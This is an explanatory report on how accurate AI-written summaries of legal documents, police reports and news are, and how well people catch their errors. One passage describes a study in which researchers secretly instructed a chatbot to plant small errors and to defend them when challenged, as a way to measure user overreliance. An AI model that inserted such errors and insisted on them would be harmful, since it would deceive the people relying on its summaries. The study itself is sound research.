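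| Lost definition | The tenant must maintain the Fixtures, which include the boiler. | The tenant must maintain fixtures such as shelves. |

A holding is the ruling that decides a case. In countries such as England and the United States, lower courts generally have to follow it, but they don't have to follow a remark the judge made in passing. A lawyer who relied on a summary that presented such a remark as the holding would be citing a real case for a rule it did not establish. A party that relied on a summary with the wrong date could lose the right to appeal, and a tenant who read only a lease summary that left out repairs might not know who has to pay for a broken boiler.

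Similar problems occur with real material. *LLM-ReSum* describes a patent that defined "RIBS" as "Radio Interface Based Synchronization". An older model, LongT5, turned this into "bribs coordination", a mistake that is easy to see. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a summary that valued a "life insurance policy" at $10 million. The witness's testimony supported the amount but did not specify life insurance.

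*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested whether models could recognize faulty summaries of Korean court decisions. In one case, the Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. It rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. One small model accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court had upheld that reasoning. Another, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that gave the right conclusion but left out why the Supreme Court disagreed with the lower court and what evidence it relied on. A lawyer could not tell from that summary whether the ruling would apply to a client in slightly different circumstances.

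### From the Australian trial to legal products

AI did poorly in an early government trial. In January and February 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, had Amazon Web Services test how well a model could summarize submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the testers chose Meta's Llama 2 70B and gave it five submissions. They asked it for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers.

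Reviewers scored the summaries without knowing which were AI-written. The AI summaries received 47% and the human ones 81%, according to Futurism. Riotact (2024) reports that the reviewers' complaints included wrong information, misplaced context and a lack of nuance. The trial used only five submissions, and the testers had little time to improve the model's instructions. ASIC expected later models to do better, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*.

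A year later, AI products for lawyers scored higher than lawyers did in a February 2025 comparison, which the benchmarking company Vals AI includes in its *Industry Reports*. Law firms supplied 20 documents and listed 197 facts that good summaries should contain. Independent lawyers, who thought it was ordinary client work, received the same instructions as the AI tools and had two weeks to respond. An AI judge then checked the summaries for each expected fact.

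| Summaries by | Expected facts included |
|---|---|
| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | 77.2% |
| Harvey Assistant | 72.1% |
| Oliver (Vecflow) | 62.4% |
| Vincent AI (vLex) | 58.9% |
| Lawyers | 50.3% |

CoCounsel's lead over the lawyers is too large to be chance, though Vincent AI's could be. But the score measures only omissions, so a summary with every expected fact and an invented deadline would score 100%. In another of the company's tests, on contract changes, Harvey Assistant's long answer included the one real change to a licence agreement, along with many changes that nobody had made.

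The scoring also favoured longer answers, which are more likely to contain a given fact. The lawyers tended to write briefly, perhaps because nobody had told them who would read the summary or why. Some of their omissions were still serious. They left out the $5,000 threshold for reporting suspicious transactions when summarizing a rule of more than 100 pages on reporting by investment advisers. Several AI tools also missed the threshold, and only Harvey Assistant included everything the law firm expected.

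Other features of the study probably raised the scores. Vals AI rechecked the facts that its judge had marked as missing, but describes no similar check of the facts marked as present. Vendors could withdraw a product before publication, and LexisNexis withdrew from the summarization test after Vals AI had written the report. In a different legal setting, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that AI grades for a Polish legal examination differed substantially from human grades.

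Vals AI concludes that lawyers can use AI summaries "with high confidence" for quick insights, followed by a more careful reading. Its results support using the summaries for quick insights better than they would support skipping the careful reading. The results also can't be used to measure how much models had improved since the Australian trial, because the two studies used different documents and scoring. Human summaries scored 81% in the Australian trial and 50.3% in Vals AI's study.

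The next edition, in October 2025, tested legal research using 200 questions about US law, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. That edition didn't update these figures.

### Long case files and contracts

A lawsuit can produce dozens of documents, and the outcome may appear in only one of them. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summarizing 100 US civil rights cases, with files of roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. It compared their summaries with those of legal experts, who spend one to four hours on each, by checking 26 kinds of information, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. The models' instructions included this list.

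The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55.3% of the listed information in the experts' summaries. Of the listed information in its own summaries, 66.6% matched the experts'. The other third may include true details that the expert left out as well as invented ones, because both count as mismatches. Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit more than they hallucinate. That is plausible, but their method can't measure how often the summaries contained unsupported statements. It also gives no human score for comparison, and a second expert would surely have differed from the first on some points.

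Gemini scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0 on three kinds of information about settlements. The settlement scores are rough because only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, but anyone reading about a settled lawsuit needs to know how it ended. Settlements usually appear once, near the end of the file, whereas the parties' names recur throughout.

Part of the problem was that most of the leading models wrote only 500 to 800 words on the longest cases, while the experts averaged about 1,200. When models read the file in pieces and added to a list of facts after each one, the share of the experts' information they found rose by 28 percentage points on average. However, wrong entries tended to stay on the list, as errors can in a hospital record. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

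Having a second model check the summary would probably not be a reliable way to catch omissions. In *TriBench-Ko*, GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on items with invented content but only 0.533 on items with omissions, where guessing would score about 0.5. Those scores also cover other court tasks, such as identifying relevant precedents, but they are consistent with what Fox and colleagues found when AI judges checked clinical notes.

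For contracts, the closest evidence concerns finding clauses. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four models on 510 contracts. When GPT-5.2 correctly detected a clause, its account of the clause contained a content error 51.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of the four, at 50.9%. Counting fabricated clauses as well raised GPT-5.2's rate to 62.4% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 65.5%, the highest of the four. Summarizing gives a model more freedom than finding clauses does, so these rates may not carry over to contract summaries.

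### Thinner evidence than in medicine

Good evidence is much scarcer for legal summaries than for medical ones. Doctors have checked AI notes sentence by sentence and graded the harm each error could do. Neither Vals AI nor Dou and colleagues counted unsupported statements or estimated how many errors could have changed a client's position or a court's decision.

*LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports that there was no public collection of legal summaries with human ratings for testing evaluation methods, so its researchers built one from patents. Farzi and colleagues describe research on summarizing depositions as largely overlooked. They built a prototype that links each fact in a summary to the page and line of testimony, but did not measure how many errors it helps lawyers find.

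In *BriefMe* (2025), a researcher with legal expertise read 30 summaries by Llama 3.1 70B of arguments in court briefs. Some would have been acceptable except for an added statement that was wrong or missing from the source. An AI judge had already given all 30 low scores, so this sample can't show how common such additions are.

Confidentiality is one reason for the shortage. Vals AI found that law firms were uncomfortable sharing their past work, or unable to, because of their duties to clients. Published judgments aren't confidential, so they would be a good starting point for a sentence-by-sentence study.

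### How judges say they use summaries

National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* describes hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. All 13 used generative AI. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, they used it mainly for lower-risk work such as planning training events, but some also used it to summarize lengthy filings. The judges were early adopters, so the interviews can't show how common such use is among judges generally.

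Many of the judges said an AI tool had directed them to a fictitious case or misdescribed a real one. They stressed that a judge must verify whatever the tool produces. Several compared AI to a judicial intern and said they delegated only questions whose general answer they already knew. Limiting AI to such questions makes sense when a judge has decided a case and wants help with the draft, but it offers little protection when the judge has not yet read the filing that the AI is summarizing.

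Several judges interviewed had decided against using AI for legal research because verifying the results took as much time as the tool saved. A judge who has to read a whole filing to check its summary could reach the same conclusion. The judges described how they check AI output, but nobody tested how many errors they catch.

More judges can now use AI to summarize legal documents. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges in His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service have access to Microsoft Copilot. Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel, suggests that judges upload briefs to get a structured summary of each party's arguments. If that summary presents one party's allegation as an agreed fact, the judge may go into the hearing misunderstanding the dispute.

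Summaries for the public carry a different risk, because a person without a lawyer may be unable to check them against the ruling. Some court systems are experimenting with using AI to write first drafts of these summaries. One American judge interviewed by Thomson Reuters gives people without lawyers plain-language summaries of her written decisions but doesn't use AI to draft them. She does use AI to help explain legal terms during hearings.

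### Police reports drafted from recordings

AI can draft police reports from body-camera recordings, and lawyers and courts may later treat these summaries as evidence. Police in Heber City, Utah, tested two such products in late 2025: Axon's Draft One, which uses the recording's audio, and Code Four, which also uses the video. The officer corrects the draft and submits it like any other report. By May 2026 the department was using AI for reports, and its chief said a report that once took an hour could take about ten minutes, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026).

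One AI-drafted police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. In FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a Heber City sergeant explains that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. In The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), the police chief instead said that the report came from the West Jordan department and that "like, 'Harry Potter'" had been on. There may have been two such reports or one story that changed in the retelling. Neither account identifies the product that wrote the draft.

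The film's dialogue was on the recording, but the software treated it as a description of the scene, which distorted who was speaking and what they were speaking about. Any officer who reads the draft will notice that the mention of a frog is an error. But if the television had been showing a crime drama and the draft had attributed a character's threat to the suspect, the sentence would have looked like ordinary evidence.

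A plausible addition can also strengthen a case. News Letter Journal's *AI-written police reports* describes a promotional video for Enforcer, another report-writing app, in which a user types "marijuana" and the app expands it into a statement that the officer recognized the substance from "training and experience". The app may have used a preset phrase instead of generating the text, but either way it added a claim about how the officer recognized the substance.

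Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Police Departments Testing AI To Generate Reports, Look At Evidence* (2026) raises the concern that AI will determine which moments in hours of video are important. Leaving out a suspect's calm reply or an officer's threat could mislead a prosecutor.

Officers were at the scene, which should help them check an AI draft, but the draft may also affect what they remember. Fortune (2024) reports that an Oklahoma City sergeant called one draft "100% accurate" even though it included the colour of a car, which he didn't remember hearing. The recording may well have captured that detail. But David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defence lawyers, warns that officers could come to remember details from the software as their own observations and later testify to them.

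The neighbouring Summit County Sheriff's Office tested Draft One with six deputies. To make sure they read the drafts, it used a setting that inserts obvious errors, which the deputy must correct before continuing. The office considered the setting necessary, but it reduced the time savings, and the office decided not to buy the product. Heber City didn't use the setting during its trial, and its chief hadn't known it existed. He expected supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports, but people who weren't at the scene would have to watch the recording to notice a plausible error.

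Axon says its own studies found no statistically significant difference by race in the completeness, consistency or severity of wording of its drafts. The Park Record could not find the more detailed report that the company had promised. Draft One doesn't keep the original draft, so outside auditors could compare the signed report with the recording but couldn't tell which errors the officer had corrected, or whether a remaining error came from the officer or the software.

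## Summaries of news

AI systems condense news in three ways. They can summarize a single article, either when a reader pastes it into a chatbot or when a publisher's software places a summary above it. They can also shorten several phone alerts into one line. These two are grounded summarization in the strict sense, because the system already has the text. The third way is to answer a question about the news, for which a chatbot or search engine must first find pages. Even if it faithfully summarizes what it reads, it may choose an old or unsuitable page, or cite one that doesn't contain the claim.

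The best-known error rates for AI and news come from such questions, so they only partly measure errors in summarizing. Evidence on summaries of single articles comes mostly from benchmarks, many of which use news stories. The evidence on alerts consists of individual mistakes.

### Alerts and article summaries

A news alert is already a summary, often a single sentence, so it contains little to cut. In late 2024 Apple introduced an iPhone feature that condensed several alerts from the same app into one short notification. In November, it shortened a New York Times alert about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "Netanyahu arrested". In December, its summary of BBC alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, charged with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. In January 2025, before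 the darts player Luke Littler had played the world championship final, another summary stated that he had won it.

The Netanyahu and Littler summaries reported something that might happen as if it already had, like the summary that presented Mr Hale's promise to replace a pipe as a finished repair. Unlike a 200-word summary, one of five or six words may not have room for "warrant" or "final". The notifications also appeared under the publisher's name, so readers could easily blame the publisher for the errors.

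After complaints from the BBC and others, Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. It brought the summaries back later that year in iOS 26, as an option users have to turn on. Apple warns them that summarizing may change the meaning of a headline, but they have to open each alert to find out whether it has. The mistakes that made the news were glaring, so they don't show how often the feature went wrong.

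Publishers that summarize their own articles can correct mistakes, but usually only after someone has noticed them. Bloomberg began putting AI-written bullet points above its articles in January 2025. The New York Times reported that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of them by the end of March, including one that gave the wrong timing for new tariffs. Bloomberg told the newspaper that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards. Both figures could be right, because a publisher with 1,000 summaries a week and a 99% success rate would still publish ten faulty ones.

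### What the BBC found

In December 2024 the BBC asked four chatbots that can search the web (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) 100 questions about the news. It normally blocks these chatbots from its website but let them in for the test, and every prompt told them to use BBC News sources where possible. Forty-five BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. In many cases the reviewer had written an article that the answer cited. The BBC published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*.

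The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least some issues in 91%. In a small test, reviewers agreed with each other only moderately. The BBC had an interest in the result because it wants more control over how AI companies use its journalism. However, hiding the chatbots' names prevented the reviewers from favouring any one company.

Two of the BBC's other headline figures concern its own articles and are closer to measuring summarization. The first is that 19% of answers citing the BBC introduced factual errors. The journalists identified 45 wrong facts, numbers or dates, and the BBC's results tables imply that 240 answers used its content, so the 19% is the number of errors divided by the number of answers. The share of answers with any error was lower if some contained more than one.

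The BBC also reported that 13% of quotations from its articles were altered or absent from the article cited. It again divided errors by answers, in this case eight faulty quotations by the 62 answers that quoted its articles. An answer can contain several quotations, so the share of faulty quotations may well have been below 13%.

Reviewers also rated how well each answer represented the BBC content it used. This rating got less publicity but is the most useful one for judging summarization. They found significant issues in 52 of the 240 answers, or 22%, and no issues in 77. The rate of significant issues ranged from 15% for ChatGPT to 34% for Gemini. The 22% probably includes some answers that credited the BBC with information from elsewhere, which are sourcing errors rather than summarization errors.

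### The test in 18 countries

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC then organized a larger test, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters working in 14 languages asked the free versions of the same four chatbots 30 common questions. Some broadcasters also asked their own questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers. The main results come from the 2,709 answers to the common questions.

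| Answers with a significant issue | All | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 45% | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| With sourcing | 31% | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |

Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, with little difference between the chatbots, and missing context was a significant problem in 14%. The 45% figure therefore depends heavily on sourcing, and especially on Gemini, which produced more than half of the significant sourcing problems. Without Gemini, about 18% of answers would have had significant sourcing problems. Gemini gave no direct link to any source in 42% of its answers.

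The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the study's finding by adding "45% of the time" to that headline. The 45% includes answers whose only significant fault was poor sourcing. A missing link prevents the reader from checking an answer, but the answer may still describe the news correctly.

### Which errors come from summarizing

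Some of the problems reported in the two studies could also appear in a summary of an article the user supplied, while others arise only when the chatbot has to search for its sources.

| Fault | Example | Possible with a supplied article? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking. | Yes |
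| Altered quotation | The family of the singer Liam Payne called him a "kind, funny and brave soul". Perplexity changed "funny" to "loving". | Yes |
| Wrong speaker | ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's praise for a minerals deal to President Zelensky. | Yes |
| Widened scope | ChatGPT and Perplexity applied a rise in the energy price cap to the whole UK. The BBC article they cited excluded Northern Ireland. | Yes |
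| Outdated page | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. | Only if the user supplies an old article |
| Wrong credit | Copilot credited BBC articles with details that seem to come from a police blog post. | No |
| Missing link | Gemini named a broadcaster as its source but linked to other sites or to none. | No |

A summary can closely follow its source and still be wrong because the source is outdated. When asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot relied on a BBC page from 2022 and wrote that Nicola Sturgeon had "recently" launched a new campaign for a referendum. She had launched it more than two years earlier and had left office in 2023.

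Perplexity made what looks more like a summarizing error when it described the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley. It said that he disappeared on Wednesday 30 October 2024 and that his body was found after a search on Sunday 3 November. Mosley had died in June, but both weekdays were correct. News reports often give only the day of the week, so the model may have added dates to match. AI scribes made a similar mistake when they turned "yesterday" into a calendar date.

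Answers about stories that develop over several days combine both kinds of error. Reviewers found significant issues other than sourcing in 47% of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A chatbot that mixes reports from different days can present an early death toll as the final one, much as a summary of a hospital record can repeat a diagnosis that a later scan ruled out.

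A chatbot can also mistake a lack of coverage for a denial. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. If a chatbot made the same mistake when summarizing a supplied file, it would report that a witness had denied something the witness never mentioned.

The studies don't show how many of the errors came from summarizing. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists lack of fidelity to a source separately from fabricated facts and outdated information, but doesn't count the errors in each category. The closest figure in the larger study is the 20% rate of accuracy problems, but it includes outdated answers that faithfully repeat an old page. It may also miss invented claims that reviewers recorded under sourcing because the cited page didn't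 contain them.

### Whether the chatbots have improved

The BBC compared its own results from the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini's rate of accuracy problems fell most, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve. ChatGPT used GPT-4o in both rounds, so there was little reason to expect improvement. The questions had also changed, which could explain part of the change in the other assistants' results.

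Those results are now old. Gemini was using 2.5 Flash in the second round, and Google and OpenAI have since released several generations of newer models. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for AI companies to take more responsibility for accuracy (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Research on Google's search engine provides better evidence on recent systems.

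### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

Google often places an AI Overview above its search results. This is a short answer, with links to sources, that a version of Gemini writes from web pages. Google says that overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might" because they draw on those pages. The argument for trusting summaries starts from the same premise, but here Google chooses the pages.

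In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews with 55,393 trending searches in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. The researchers used another company's model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split each overview into self-contained claims of one fact each. The model then compared every claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited and gave it one of five labels.

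| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim. | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other. | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim. | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim. | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. One overview described Artemis II, a crewed NASA mission, as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The "omitted" claims are claims the overviews added, and Xu and colleagues did not measure what the overviews left out.

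The overviews averaged about 13 claims each, and 41.9% of overviews had full support for every claim. The other 58.1% averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims each. If each claim had independently had a one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of 13-claim overviews would have been fully supported. Differences in length explain some of the gap between 22% and 41.9%, but errors probably cluster in some overviews here too.

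Two people checked 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two labels were too lenient. The model was less reliable at the first step, extracting facts. In a sample of 100 overviews, it missed about one fact in six, so the audit never checked those facts.

Other features of the method make the 11.0% too high. The researchers didn't collect the text of videos and social media posts, which made up about 14% of the cited pages, so some claims that seemed unsupported may have come from them. Xu and colleagues calculate that if these videos and posts supported every contradicted or missing claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. That figure is too low, because a supporting video wouldn't remove a contradiction on another cited page. The contradicted claims would only move from "incorrect" to "ambiguous". If they are still counted,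 the same assumption gives a minimum of about 6.7%.

Some pages had also changed before the researchers collected them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because weather pages no longer showed the temperatures and forecasts that the overviews reported. The share of claims with support was above average for politics, at 93.7%, and highest for health, at 94.8%. But only 162 overviews were about politics and 74 about health, because two thirds of the searches concerned sports and entertainment.

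*Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026), another study of overviews, reports a much worse result for health. It covers 3,474 overviews on medical questions. An automatic detector found support for only 47.1% of the statements it could compare with their citations. The detector was stricter than human reviewers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%.

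The difference from 94.8% is too large to come mainly from the detectors' mistakes. The medical study compared each statement with the citation attached to it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview. If Google attaches the first link to a statement that only the third link supports, the statement passes Xu and colleagues' test but fails the medical study's. A reader who clicks the attached link will find no support for the statement, even though the model didn't invent it. The questions also differed, and trending health searches may be easier to answer than the questions in the medical study.

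The audit by Xu and colleagues is the more relevant of the two for someone who supplies a single document, because the AI then has no link to choose. But its rate doesn't measure grounded summarization, because Google's system searches for its own material and can use data that doesn't appear in the cited text, such as live weather readings. The 2.7% of claims that contradict a cited page are stronger evidence of errors in summarizing, though the model may have used another source instead of the page it contradicted.

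### The Munich ruling

In a judgment dated 28 May, the Munich Regional Court held Google responsible for a false AI Overview, treating AI Overviews as Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). According to an English translation of the judgment, the case began with searches in January that combined a publisher's name with the German word for a scam. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) describes an overview that began by confirming the publisher's "dubious business practices", then listed warning signs and offered advice.

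*Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google's system confused two Munich publishers with companies that did have a bad reputation, although none of the linked pages connected them. This can happen whenever a model combines several documents. Even if every page is accurate and the model describes the misconduct correctly, the summary is false if it attributes the misconduct to the wrong company.

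*A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts have long held ordinary search engines only indirectly liable for what appears on the pages they list. A Munich court held Google directly liable because its AI overview reworded and organized the material and made claims that the pages did not. The court issued a temporary injunction prohibiting Google from repeating the false claims.

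Google argued that users could check the results themselves, but the court did not accept that this was their responsibility. The court also distinguished between checking whether a web page is true and checking whether a summary matches it. A search engine can't easily investigate the claims of every website it lists, but Google could compare an overview with its sources "even without contacting the third parties", according to the judgment as quoted in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Google could therefore have discovered that the overview didn't match its sources without knowing whether it was true.

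The publishers had given Google a chance to make that comparison. Their lawyer complained by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process the email, and the publishers then complained again through an online form. On 24 February Google asked them for more information.

In a statement quoted in Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), Google said that it planned to appeal the ruling and that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors", not how overviews generally present web content. The judgment applies to text that Google shows in search results. It doesn't decide who is responsible when a user supplies a document, receives a false summary and passes it on.

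## How well people catch the errors

Google argued in its defence in Munich that users could check the results themselves. This resembles the fourth premise, that the reader has the source and will catch any remaining errors. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, describes the same expectation in medicine, where the clinician makes the final check of an AI tool's output. It warns that this relies on people being effective and consistent reviewers, "an assumption that does not always hold true".

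The number that tests the premise is the detection rate, the share of errors that the person using the summary notices and corrects. Some errors are absurd enough to notice without the source, like the police officer who turned into a frog. A plausible error usually requires a comparison, so the detection rate for such errors depends on two things:

detection rate = share of errors the reader compares with the source × share of those the reader then notices

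Suppose a reader checks a quarter of the statements in a summary against the source and notices 90% of the errors in those statements. If errors are spread evenly through the summary, the reader catches about 23% of them (0.25 × 0.9). Checking the same statements more carefully could raise that to 25% at most.

### Why a quick check misses errors

Most people ask for a summary because they don't want to read the source. If a case file takes two hours to read and its summary takes five minutes, comparing the two in full takes more than two hours, which is longer than reading the file alone. To save time, the reader can check only a few points, and nothing in the summary shows where something has been left out.

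In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people from two universities used a chatbot built on GPT-4 to summarize a 700-word science article. Participants had 15 minutes. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to include 11 small errors and to stand by them if anyone objected. For example, where the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, the chatbot wrote "cells".

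The researchers logged clicks, scrolling and typing, and looked for habits linked to how many of the errors people kept. Some people scrolled through the task page near the start, apparently to read the article before using the chatbot's summary. This habit never appeared in the groups that kept the most errors. People in those groups tended to copy and paste long passages with little editing. One of them said that after a "rough review" the summary seemed "basically consistent with the article".

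It probably was, since changing "particulates" to "cells" leaves most of the article's points intact. The article takes about three minutes to read, so the time limit doesn't fully explain why people skipped it. But the study can't show that reading the source first prevents errors, because careful people may be more likely to read first and to check afterwards.

People also seem to decide how much to check by how hard the request feels. *VizCopilot* (2025) tested a workplace chatbot that displayed the files it was using. Participants were less likely to check answers when their requests "felt" simple, and this feeling was often mistaken. "Summarize this file" sounds simple even when the file is long and contradictory.

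### When errors are rare

Even people who are looking for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with cluttered images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people give up each search sooner after seeing many images with nothing to find.

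In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff describe that experiment and report their own version from 2007. Twenty young adults searched 1,400 images for a tool among toys, birds and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
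|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Among people who could correct themselves, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "nothing there". But each group had only ten people, so the rise from 4% to 10% could still be real.

This result limits what we can infer about reading from the effect. People in the experiment spent less than three seconds per image on average, while a doctor can reread a sentence as often as needed before signing a note. Misses from pressing a key too quickly should therefore be less of a problem with summaries.

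Other causes of missed rare targets could still apply to people checking summaries. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, which can also happen during slow reading. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect outside the laboratory, in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and describes it as difficult to reduce. However, Fleck and Mitroff had cited an earlier radiology study that found no significant effect, so the evidence on radiologists is mixed.

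People who work with text can also miss rare problems. In a simulated office job, people handled 300 emails, some of which contained a cyberattack. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the messages.

In *Normal blindness*, a review of such failures, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue that people overlook typos for the same reason they miss a clearly visible letter in a search task. The eyes take in more than the brain can fully process, but people feel they have seen everything. The review also describes an experiment in which people looked for specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for anything in a broad category, such as any animal. They missed far more of the objects they knew only by category.

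Someone who reads a note for "anything wrong" has an even vaguer target. The experiment suggests that a doctor might catch more errors by checking the allergies, then the doses, then the dates, just as AI judges find more omissions when they work through a list of facts. But the experiment used pictures of objects, and participants didn't have to judge whether a sentence was accurate.

The comparison with visual search also has a more basic limit. People can see a missing tool or misspelled word, but a summary saying the surveyor "ruled out a second leak" looks normal, and readers can learn only from the source that the surveyor could not rule it out. The laboratory miss rates therefore can't be used as estimates for summaries, and readers who don't open the source could do much worse.

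Whether errors in summaries count as rare depends on whether the reader is checking single sentences or whole notes. In the GPT-4 consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, hallucinated sentences were about as rare as the rarest targets in these experiments. But nearly a third of the commercial scribes' notes had a verified failure. A doctor who approves a note one sentence at a time will mostly see sound sentences, even if many of the notes need correcting.

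### Reliable tools and busy people

Research on automation gives another reason to expect people to check summaries poorly. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of people supervising automated systems, such as pilots. They found that complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated task, arises when people also have manual tasks competing for their attention. For instance, a pilot busy steering may stop watching a gauge that the system is supposed to watch.

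AHRQ adds that people are especially poor at monitoring highly reliable systems. It distinguishes this complacency from automation bias (accepting output too readily), which is more likely under time pressure or a heavy workload. Hospitals often introduce AI to relieve heavy workloads, so the clinicians who would benefit most from a draft may have little attention to spare for checking it.

Pilots monitor their instruments while doing other tasks, so the comparison with them fits a doctor who signs a batch of notes between patients better than one who sits down only to review a draft. Readers of summaries may also have less chance to learn from their mistakes. A pilot can notice a failed instrument from the way the aircraft behaves, but a doctor who overlooks a missing allergy may never find out, and may come to trust the tool more because nothing seems to go wrong.

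Relying on AI scribes could also make it harder for doctors to check the notes from memory. People tend to remember information better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. AHRQ suggests that clinicians who use scribes may therefore recall less about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

Researchers can measure a detection rate directly by planting known errors and counting how many people remove. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this in a second study, separate from their test of two AI scribes. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area and showed them 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and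 cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

| Planted error | Type |
|---|---|
| A mistake in the name of a drug | False statement |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | False statement |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission |
| A general reply about stomach viruses to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes | Omission |

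PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty AI drafts of replies to patients. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without editing it. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that the doctor found the error.

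Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements. Five of the 20 noticed the ketoacidosis omission, and no more than seven caught any of the other errors. The study used only two drafts of each type, so it can't rule out a real difference. AI judges, by contrast, were far worse at catching omissions than additions.

These drafts were replies, not summaries, which matters most for omissions. The physicians could see the patient's message, so any doctor who took in the child's symptoms had a reason to ask why the reply didn't mention an emergency. When a summary of a long hospital record omits a fact, that fact may be on a page the doctor has never opened. Omissions in summaries might therefore be considerably harder to catch than the result for replies suggests.

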